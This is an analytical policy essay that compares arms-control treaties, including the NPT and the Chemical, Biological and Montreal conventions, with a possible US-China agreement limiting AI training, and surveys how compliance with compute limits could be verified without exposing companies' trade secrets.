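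Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear energy only if they keep their promise not to build weapons. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. A reactor's operator keeps records of its fuel, and IAEA inspectors compare them with their own measurements. The article also requires that these checks avoid hampering members' economic or technological development. An electricity company can run a reactor for profit as long as it can account for its fuel.

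A weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that lawful work can bring a country close to a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually needs 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. But reaching 4 percent takes roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90, because most of the other isotope has been removed by then. Article X of the treaty also lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

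Permitted data centres would create the same problem. If an AI treaty copied the NPT's three-month notice period, the other government would have about four months to react, including the 29 days the company in the earlier breakout example needed for its training run.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for inspections under an AI deal, which would have to bind the United States and China equally. Its Article III requires inspections only in countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. It does not require either the United States or China to open its civil industry to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though both have accepted some inspections voluntarily.

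Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest thing in these treaties to a licence for a dangerous project. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. The article promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. The nuclear powers would carry out the explosions for them under international observation. The treaty bans these countries from owning "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, because its negotiators saw no way to build a device for peaceful explosions that couldn't also be used as a weapon.

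India never joined the NPT and so never accepted that rule. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that the test did not break that promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

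India could argue that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful because its agreement with Canada relied on the word "peaceful" and gave international inspectors no right to track the plutonium. In response to the test, countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and largely cut off India's civil nuclear industry for more than three decades. An AI deal between two countries would leave a similar loophole if a company in a third country could train a huge model on American chips and call it research. Washington and Beijing would need to agree on shared export conditions as well as limits at home.

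The exception for peaceful explosions gradually lost its relevance, mainly for lack of customers. The United States ended its programme in 1977 after 27 tests. The gas they produced was radioactive, and nobody wanted to buy it. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions and stopped in 1988. No country ever received one under Article V. During the 1996 negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China insisted on an exception for peaceful explosions until June, then accepted a clause that would let members reconsider the matter later by consensus. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it.

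Governments could easily drop this exception because no industry depended on it. Companies licensed to train large AI models would have paying customers from the first day, so the licences would be much harder to withdraw if they proved to be a mistake.

### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent, because it regulates private companies in every member country, including the United States and China. It took effect in April 1997 and had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections.

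OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Almost any rule that banned poisons by name would have crippled the chemical industry or missed new poisons. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A factory may therefore make plastics from phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War.

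The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on quantity help inspectors check whether a factory's work is peaceful. They cannot see what the owner intends, but they can compare the amount of phosgene in the tanks with the amount of plastic the factory ships. An AI treaty could use a similar comparison. If a company said it ran 100,000 chips to serve customers, inspectors could check whether it had enough customers to keep the chips busy. This comparison would be rougher, because a chip can switch from serving customers to training within minutes and leaves no chemical stockpile to measure.

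Another clause protects manufacturers that unavoidably make a weapons chemical as a by-product. Their plants do not count as weapons factories if the chemical stays within 3 percent of total output and they accept declaration and inspection. Developers of AI models that find software flaws face a similar problem, but a percentage limit would not work for them because nobody can say what share of a model's abilities is dangerous.

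The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, to determine who is inspected, and adds a category for factories whose equipment could make something more dangerous than their current product. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, which have little or no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as the ink ingredient, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. The thresholds for Schedules 1 and 2 come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 comes from acts.co.za's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, and those for other plants come from India's National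 Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of the rest comes from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| Category | A site must declare its work above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year, for research or medical laboratories | Any declared site | 24 hours | No limit |
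| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules are lightest for the chemicals with the most commercial use. A medical laboratory that makes 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year is exempt from both declaration and inspection. A site that handles 5 kilograms of the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals must file a declaration but does not face routine inspections. At 15 kilograms, the site can be inspected, but no more than twice in a calendar year unless another government makes a formal accusation. An AI deal could similarly set one compute threshold for reporting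 and a higher one for inspection.

The convention lets a country hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. It also limits the equipment at the country's main production site, which may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres or a line set up for continuous operation. A government that wanted to cheat would have to rebuild the plant, which takes time and is visible. Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to AI by proposing slow cables between permitted chips.

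The lists have needed corrections. The original text required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical to another country. This made it awkward to ship saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for diagnostic tests, so in October 1999 members exempted medical shipments of 5 milligrams or less from the waiting period. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in June 2020, two years after an attack with one in England. The outdated list weakened inspections, but Novichoks were already illegal as weapons because the purpose test covers every toxic chemical, listed or not. An AI treaty whose ban depended wholly on a FLOP figure would have no purpose test to fall back on if that figure became outdated.

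### Inspectors in the factory

The British guide describes what a company can expect from an inspection. A team of two to four inspectors arrives with government escorts. The company has up to three hours to explain what the site does, and the inspectors then agree on a plan with the company. They walk through the declared plant, read production records and may take samples. They are looking for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, signs that someone has diverted material, and differences between the site and its paperwork. In Britain, inspectors have typically visited a Schedule 1 site every two to three years and a Schedule 2 site every three to four years.

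The OPCW long planned 241 industry inspections a year, most of them at plants that make unscheduled chemicals. More than 80 countries have plants open to inspection, according to Diplomat Magazine, so the average was about three visits per country. The number fell during the pandemic, and the plan for 2024 and 2025 was 200 a year. In March 2026 Britain was still asking members to restore the old figure, according to its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). These figures exclude inspections of weapons stocks and former weapons plants, of which there had been 3,518 by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

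Inspections every few years suit a chemical plant, which makes much the same product for decades. An AI developer can finish a forbidden training run in a month, so frontier data centres would need closer monitoring. They are more like Schedule 1 sites, where the OPCW installs monitoring instruments as well as inspecting them. This is practical because there are so few Schedule 1 sites, and an AI agreement would also cover few data centres if its compute threshold were high enough.

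Chemical companies were afraid of losing their recipes to competitors. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion into lawful work and repeats the NPT's language about not hampering development (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*). OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits inspectors to requesting the information they need and forbids them to record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. A government can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the factory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends, and the director-general can discipline anyone who breaks them.

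Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if secrets leak anyway. A chemical company may be able to accept that, because a competitor that learns part of a process still has to build a plant. An AI company would lose more, because a thief who copies a model's parameters has the finished product. The United States was not fully satisfied even with the chemical rules. Its implementing law bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

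American manufacturers nevertheless campaigned for the convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then their main trade body, had advised the negotiators for years and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. The companies didn't want to be associated with poison gas, and they had helped shape inspections they could tolerate. Before finishing the text, governments had run trial inspections at plants in their own countries, partly to learn how a visit might expose confidential information. The British guide also mentions intensive consultations with industry before the treaty took effect.

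American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Three years after it entered into force, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the companies would have risked losing exports worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI deal could put similar pressure on third countries by denying them chips or models, but it would do little to keep the United States and China in the deal, because each could still sell to its own large market.

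The comparison with AI is weakest on the cost to companies. Chemical companies gave up products that hardly any of them sold, while the best-selling AI models are general-purpose systems close to the frontier. AI companies would be agreeing to limits on their main business, so they would probably be less enthusiastic.

The convention has not stopped governments that were determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW (2025) concluded that the country's former rulers had continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead it about the size of their weapons programme. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero), Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty and accused it of using Novichok in England in 2018 and toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such accusations.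 Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at twelve hours' notice, but according to the British guide, no government has ever done so.

These accusations concern state programmes and armed forces, and routine visits to declared factories were never likely to catch the alleged activity. The line between state and commercial work would be less clear for AI, because private companies build the most capable systems and their governments may also want to use them.

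### Biological weapons and the failure of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included a purpose test two decades before the chemical treaty did. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, which leaves vaccine makers free to work. But it did not set up a body of inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, built an enormous secret weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and biotechnology organisation, where the exemption for peaceful industry gave it cover.

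From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its draft confidentiality article borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the promise to work in the least intrusive manner. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. That December, the United States tried to end the negotiating mandate, and the talks never recovered.

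Trade secrets were one of three stated objections, and the historical record does not show that that objection would have been enough on its own. But American drug companies had strongly opposed routine inspections. A new drug may depend on a particular strain of microbe, which a visitor could collect with a swab.

The objections to the biological protocol were also connected. Quantities matter less in biology than in chemistry, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. The tanks that grow microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a plant can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. To learn anything useful, inspectors would have had to look closely at the strains and methods that companies wanted to keep secret, and even that might have proved little. The chemical treaty gave governments a useful check that companies could tolerate. Critics thought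 inspections under the biological protocol would be too intrusive for companies and of little use to governments.

AI has something in common with both chemistry and biology. Training a frontier model resembles bulk chemistry, since it takes a large, expensive site and a measurable amount of input. A finished model is more like a microbe, because it is easy to carry and can be copied at almost no cost. A ban on research into training methods would also be closer to the biological case, because the evidence would be mostly ideas and code. Negotiators who want an agreement like the chemical one would have to focus on large training runs and ask for little else.

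### Exemptions that shrank

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It concerns ordinary products more than weapons, and its exemptions have the best record of shrinking over time. Rich countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most purposes at the end of 1995. A government could still request an "essential use" exemption if the product was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative existed. It had to name the use, the quantity and the year. A panel of technical experts reviewed the request, and the treaty's members then voted on it.

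Most of these requests were for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Drug companies developed inhalers with other propellants, and the exemption became unnecessary. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013. The replacements had new patents and cost patients more than the old generic versions.

Farmers received a similar exemption for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. Rich countries banned it from 2005 but allowed "critical uses" where losing it suddenly would have disrupted a market. American strawberry and tomato growers relied heavily on this exemption. The United States obtained about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, or 37 percent of what it had used in 1991, and other governments complained that this was too much to count as an exception. But the amount fell almost every year, dropping more than 97 percent to about 235 tonnes for 2016,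 the last year the United States had such an exemption.

A different methyl bromide exemption has hardly shrunk. It allows exporters to fumigate cargo and timber to keep pests out of other countries, and no government has to apply for a yearly amount. Worldwide use for this purpose has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year. This is partly because some importing countries require the treatment, but the comparison still suggests that exemptions shrink when their users must keep asking for them.

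Under this approach, the drug company in the earlier example would get permission for one training run but no standing right to train medical models. Before the next run, it would have to show that a smaller or narrower model could not do the job. The company would dislike the uncertainty, and a yearly decision could be too slow for a field where methods change within months.

The ozone exemptions also shrank because inventors found substitutes that permanently solved the problem. In AI, the usual substitute for a large training run is a more efficient method, which would also reduce the computing power needed to develop the dangerous capability.

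The ozone treaty also has the advantage that air monitoring can detect violations without access to factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling, and researchers later used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the discovery. Satellites can find a large data centre, but air measurements can't show whether its chips are being used to train a model or to serve customers.

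### Should the United States talk but sign nothing?

In May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China about AI but avoid formal agreements. It supports a crisis channel, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, and points to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. It fears that talks will drift into binding limits that only the honest side would keep.

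R Street takes its evidence from two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced its exit in 1934 and then built without restriction. R Street argues that the other navies had by then organised themselves around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the second treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but broke it in secret. R Street blames both failures on weak verification and on how little a country lost by defecting. It thinks these problems would be worse with AI, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and because lawful research looks the same as forbidden research.

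The naval example fits this explanation badly. Tonnage was fairly easy to check, as R Street's own comparison assumes. Japan understated the size of some ships, but the system ended because Japan left it openly, with two years' notice. The treaty had also held Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. The United States was weak at sea in the 1930s partly because Congress for years did not pay for all the smaller warships the treaties allowed. To show that the treaty favoured Japan, one would have to know what both countries would have built without it, and the United States had far more industry.

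Still, judging by this history, a country that stops training large models for ten years may lose the staff, suppliers and habits it would need to start again quickly if it left the deal. Milder limits would cause less of this damage, because companies would keep building and selling models.

The biological example is much stronger. The Soviet Union did cheat on a vast scale, and treaty members had no inspectors to find out. R Street also cites South Africa and Iraq, but Iraq had only signed the treaty and did not ratify it until 1991. The example counts against signing an agreement that nobody can check, which is a narrower conclusion than R Street's. The chemical treaty combines a very similar purpose test with declarations, thresholds and inspections. Industry accepted that treaty, and it has lasted for nearly thirty years.

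Whether AI is more like chemistry or biology depends on what the treaty restricts. R Street claims that a lawful research programme cannot be told from an unlawful one. That is persuasive for a ban on research into better algorithms, as in the MIRI draft, but less so for a limit on large training runs, which take thousands of chips in a known building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers some agreements verifiable, for example with special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for sensitive calculations, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Somebody would first have to build and install the special-purpose hardware, so R Street's claim is more persuasive for an agreement signed today.

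R Street could also reply that chemical weapons were easy to give up. The United States had already decided to destroy its own, and it could respond to a chemical attack in other ways. A secret lead in AI might be worth far more to a country that cheated than a secret stock of sarin. If so, the inspections that were good enough for chemical weapons would not be good enough for AI, and the chemical treaty's success would be little reason for confidence in an AI deal.

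In the earlier cases, governments could experiment before committing to an agreement. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit with easing the way to arms control agreements during an intense rivalry. The two countries had signed two treaties in the 1970s limiting the size of nuclear explosions, one of which covered peaceful explosions. Both treaties entered into force in 1990, after negotiators had agreed new rules for checking compliance.

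American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss something similar for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to ask how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They want the two countries to work together on methods for checking, and caution that some are much less mature than others. A trial at one American and one Chinese data centre would commit neither government to a limit, so even R Street might accept it. It would also let AI companies find out what inspectors would see before anyone signed an agreement, as chemical companies could before 1997.

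## Could compliance be checked without exposing trade secrets?

To enforce a limit on training, an inspector would need to know where a country's AI chips are, what they are running, and how much compute any large run has used. The company that owns the chips would want to keep its model weights, training methods and customers' data secret. Counting the chips would reveal none of this, but finding out what they are running could reveal all of it. Most of the tools that would prevent such exposure are still prototypes or designs.

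Companies have reason to worry that inspections would expose their trade secrets. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Whoever is right, an American AI company would not want Chinese inspectors near its model weights, and a Chinese company would suspect American inspectors of working for an intelligence agency.

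Arms-control inspectors deal with such fears through managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance, as in the confidentiality rules for chemical plants. Managed access is easier when inspectors can measure a physical signal. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts. An AI model gives off no such signal. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

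Inspectors can only check a specific claim, such as "this building ran no training job above 10²⁴ FLOP in March", and not a general promise to develop AI responsibly. The US and China made a less specific promise than that building claim in 2015, when each said its government would not support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites this agreement as unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

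In a joint US-Chinese paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check specific claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Most mechanisms other researchers have proposed fit under these headings. Oversight relies on people with a right of access, such as inspectors and auditors. Proof relies on records and calculations that a distrustful outsider can check. Infrastructure relies on chips, cables and buildings that make cheating slow or easy to spot.

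### Oversight

Inspectors would probably start by tracking chips through a register, which doesn't require them to see any code. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each country declares its AI data centres and lists the owner and location of every chip in them. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unseen between visits. Joint monitoring at the gates would catch chips on their way out.

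Registering new chips would be fairly easy because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them in November 2024.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute through remote access to chips abroad, largely in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the department enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, the licence files would contain much of the information needed for a treaty register.

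*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could introduce in about a year to verify the location, users and uses of exported chips. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

A register can't show that a country has declared everything. Satellites can spot the construction of a large data centre, but *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that the case for detecting sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis. Nobody has established the size of the smallest detectable site. At the rate used in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 chips would need about a month. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for enforcing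 a high ceiling than a low one.

Employees could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. But an engineer who reported a secret project to a foreign government would risk prosecution unless both countries' laws protected such reports.

The direct cost to companies looks modest. They would have to keep records, escort visitors and perhaps move small clusters into larger buildings. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Trust is the bigger problem, since inspectors might also be spies. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, each number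 reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Proof

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre logs every job its chips perform. Inspectors choose some entries, and a separate data centre that both sides trust runs those jobs again. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. The operator then adds up the logged hours to show that too few remain for a forbidden training run. The trusted data centre reports only whether each entry was correct.

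For this to work, the company has to send its code, and often its weights, to the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Neither government has such a data centre, and each would worry about who guards it.

Confidential computing offers a partial solution. The hardware seals off a program and its data so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read them, and it produces a signed statement of which program ran. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips support it. It is probably good enough to start with, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, has piloted the approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and Lawfare says it could work at scale today.

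Scher and Thiergart are less confident, because existing chips may not withstand a government that possesses them and can spend billions on breaking in. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the pilot involved a company and a friendly government, neither of which had much reason to attack the other's hardware. Oxford Martin similarly distinguishes between low-sensitivity work, for which confidential computing is already possible on a limited scale, and the most sensitive work, which would need serious investment in data centre security.

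Cryptography could reduce the need to trust hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (November 2026) described a tool that proves a specific model produced a specific reply. The company first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply being checked, it then computes a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning the checker learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights.

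Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. Proving a 1,024-token reply then took around nine seconds on one H100, and checking the proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving every reply would be impractical because it would take about 72 times as much computing per chip as normal service, but proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 percent.

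FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the published paper, the formal proofs and the working code all describe exactly the same system. It also shows only where a reply came from, so the chip that produced the reply could have been used to train a forbidden model at another time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could keep the fingerprints without reading the data, and later ask the operator to account for some of it. The fingerprints would be raw evidence, so someone would still have to check that the declared work was real and lawful.

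Some Chinese scholars also want evidence of this kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong complains that outsiders have little way to see whether only the developer assesses an American model before release or outside institutions do too. With a cryptographic proof, Chinese officials would at least not have to take an American company's word, and American officials would not have to take a Chinese company's.

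### Infrastructure

The slow cables suggested in the MIRI draft would make secret training harder. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of gradients at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, while a reply of a thousand tokens takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Customers would still get their replies, but the pods could not efficiently train a large model together.

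Inspectors would check the cables and monitor them with cameras, without access to code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if governments need a method soon, because it requires only minor changes to existing technology.

How well slow connections between pods prevent large training runs depends on the ceiling on training compute. A single pod of 128 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would need other checks as well under that draft. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same pod more than sixty years, though methods for training across slow connections are improving. The company loses some business, because a connection slow enough to stop training may be too slow for customers who want images or video.

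Scher and Thiergart also describe a more flexible device, a small secure processor that sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The processor could count the AI chip's operations, compare its memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would destroy the AI chip. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had built in a backdoor, which would be difficult because one of them probably supervised the factory. Designing the device jointly might ease that suspicion.

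Plan A would go further. According to Astral Codex Ten, its chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either government stop them from running at any time. A company using these chips would have to trust a rival government not to shut down its service during a trade dispute.

The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, which assume strong political support.

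| Method | Time to prepare | What the company reveals | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year | Number and location of chips | That no large stock is missing |
| Counting chips on site | Under a year | The inside of the building | That inspectors are not spying |
| Joint monitoring at the gates | Under two years | Deliveries and removals | That there is no other way out |
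| Re-running declared jobs | Depends on building a trusted data centre | Code and weights, inside that data centre | Its hardware and guards |
| Slow connections between pods | Minor changes to existing equipment | Cables and network equipment | That training still needs fast connections |
| Signals that locate chips | Two to four years | Approximate location | That nobody can copy a chip's secret key |
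| Secure processor in a sealed enclosure | One to two years, then about a year to produce and fit | Whatever the two sides program it to report | The designers and the factory |

### A data centre that says it only serves customers

Suppose a deal bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company says its data centre of 10,000 chips only serves customers. It declares that over thirty days the chips ran one model with 100 billion parameters and produced 12 trillion tokens. It also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights.

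Inspectors count the chips and multiply by the hours available, so 10,000 chips over 720 hours gives 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in training, a run at the ceiling takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or just under a tenth of the total. The company therefore has to account for more than nine-tenths of its chips' time.

A supervised test shows that one chip produces 500 tokens a second with this model. At that speed, 12 trillion tokens take about 6.67 million chip-hours, which leaves 533,000 unexplained. That is enough for a training run of about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the ceiling. Two such months together would be enough for a run well above it. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over many months, because a training run can stop and resume.

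The company says that the unexplained time was mostly at night, when demand was low, and that it had switched the chips off. Electricity records can confirm this, since a chip that is off draws no power. They are less reliable for showing what a busy chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training, for example by accepting a 20 percent slowdown. They suggest letting an inspector review the code once while recording the chips' power use during approved work. After that, the inspector would check only whether new power readings matched the recorded ones.

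If the idle time checks out, any forbidden run must be hidden in the 6.67 million hours logged as customer service. About 10.4 percent of the log would then be false. Inspectors pick entries at random, and the company proves each one or has the trusted data centre run it again. If a fraction f of the log is false, the chance of picking at least one false entry in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With thirty checks, the chance of catching the run is about 96 percent. At a site ten times as large, a run of the same size would make up about 1 percent of the log, and thirty checks would catch it 27 percent of the time. Inspectors would need nearly 290 checks for a 95 percent chance. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would cause the same difficulty at the smaller site. The formula also assumes that every check of a false entry exposes it and that the company cannot influence which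 entries the inspectors pick.

The weights, the code and the customers' questions could all stay secret if the sealed hardware worked as intended. But the inspectors would learn how many chips the company has and how many tokens it sells. A competitor would pay for those figures, and cryptography can't hide them because they are part of the claim being checked.

Some doubt would also remain about who the customers are. A company could generate material for reinforcement learning and log it as service to a customer. An auditor could compare the log with invoices and bank payments, but a friendly firm might be paying the bills. The company could show that a large ordinary training run in this building was very unlikely, but it couldn't prove that its country was complying, because inspectors would know nothing about chips missing from the register.

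### Why permission is harder to check than a ban

A ban on using any AI chips would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off. David (in Somerville) (2026) argued in a LessWrong post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion fits Scher and Thiergart's judgment two years earlier that most methods needed years of research.

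Each permitted use gives inspectors more to check. If chips may only be used to generate text for customers, inspectors can concentrate on cables and logs. If a drug company may also train a large biology model under licence, inspectors must measure the training run, examine the training data to see whether the model is specialised, test the model's abilities, and confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. Checking the data and methods risks exposing what the company most wants to keep secret.

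A higher limit, by contrast, makes compliance easier to check. At a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the data centre in the example would need all its chips for more than nine months to break the rule, so inspectors could tolerate large gaps in its log and ignore smaller sites. The easiest deal to check would set a high ceiling and grant few exceptions above it. This would also suit most businesses, but it would not satisfy people who think models well below that ceiling are already dangerous.

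Research bans are an exception to this pattern, because forbidding all work on a training method does not make that work visible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might verify such bans and acknowledges that research on verification could also help evaders. Inspectors would face much the same difficulty that contributed to the failure of the biological protocol.

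A War on the Rocks article warns that the problems can make each other worse. Better monitoring reveals more about a country's AI programme, so the country asks for limits on what inspectors may see. Those limits leave more doubt, which opponents at home use to demand more monitoring. The article takes as its test case a milder deal, in which the two countries would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Even then, a leader who expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to take part.

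### Who would do the checking

Neither government has an agency that could run such inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), written in June, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models usually lack the power to order anything, and the officials with that power lack the expertise.

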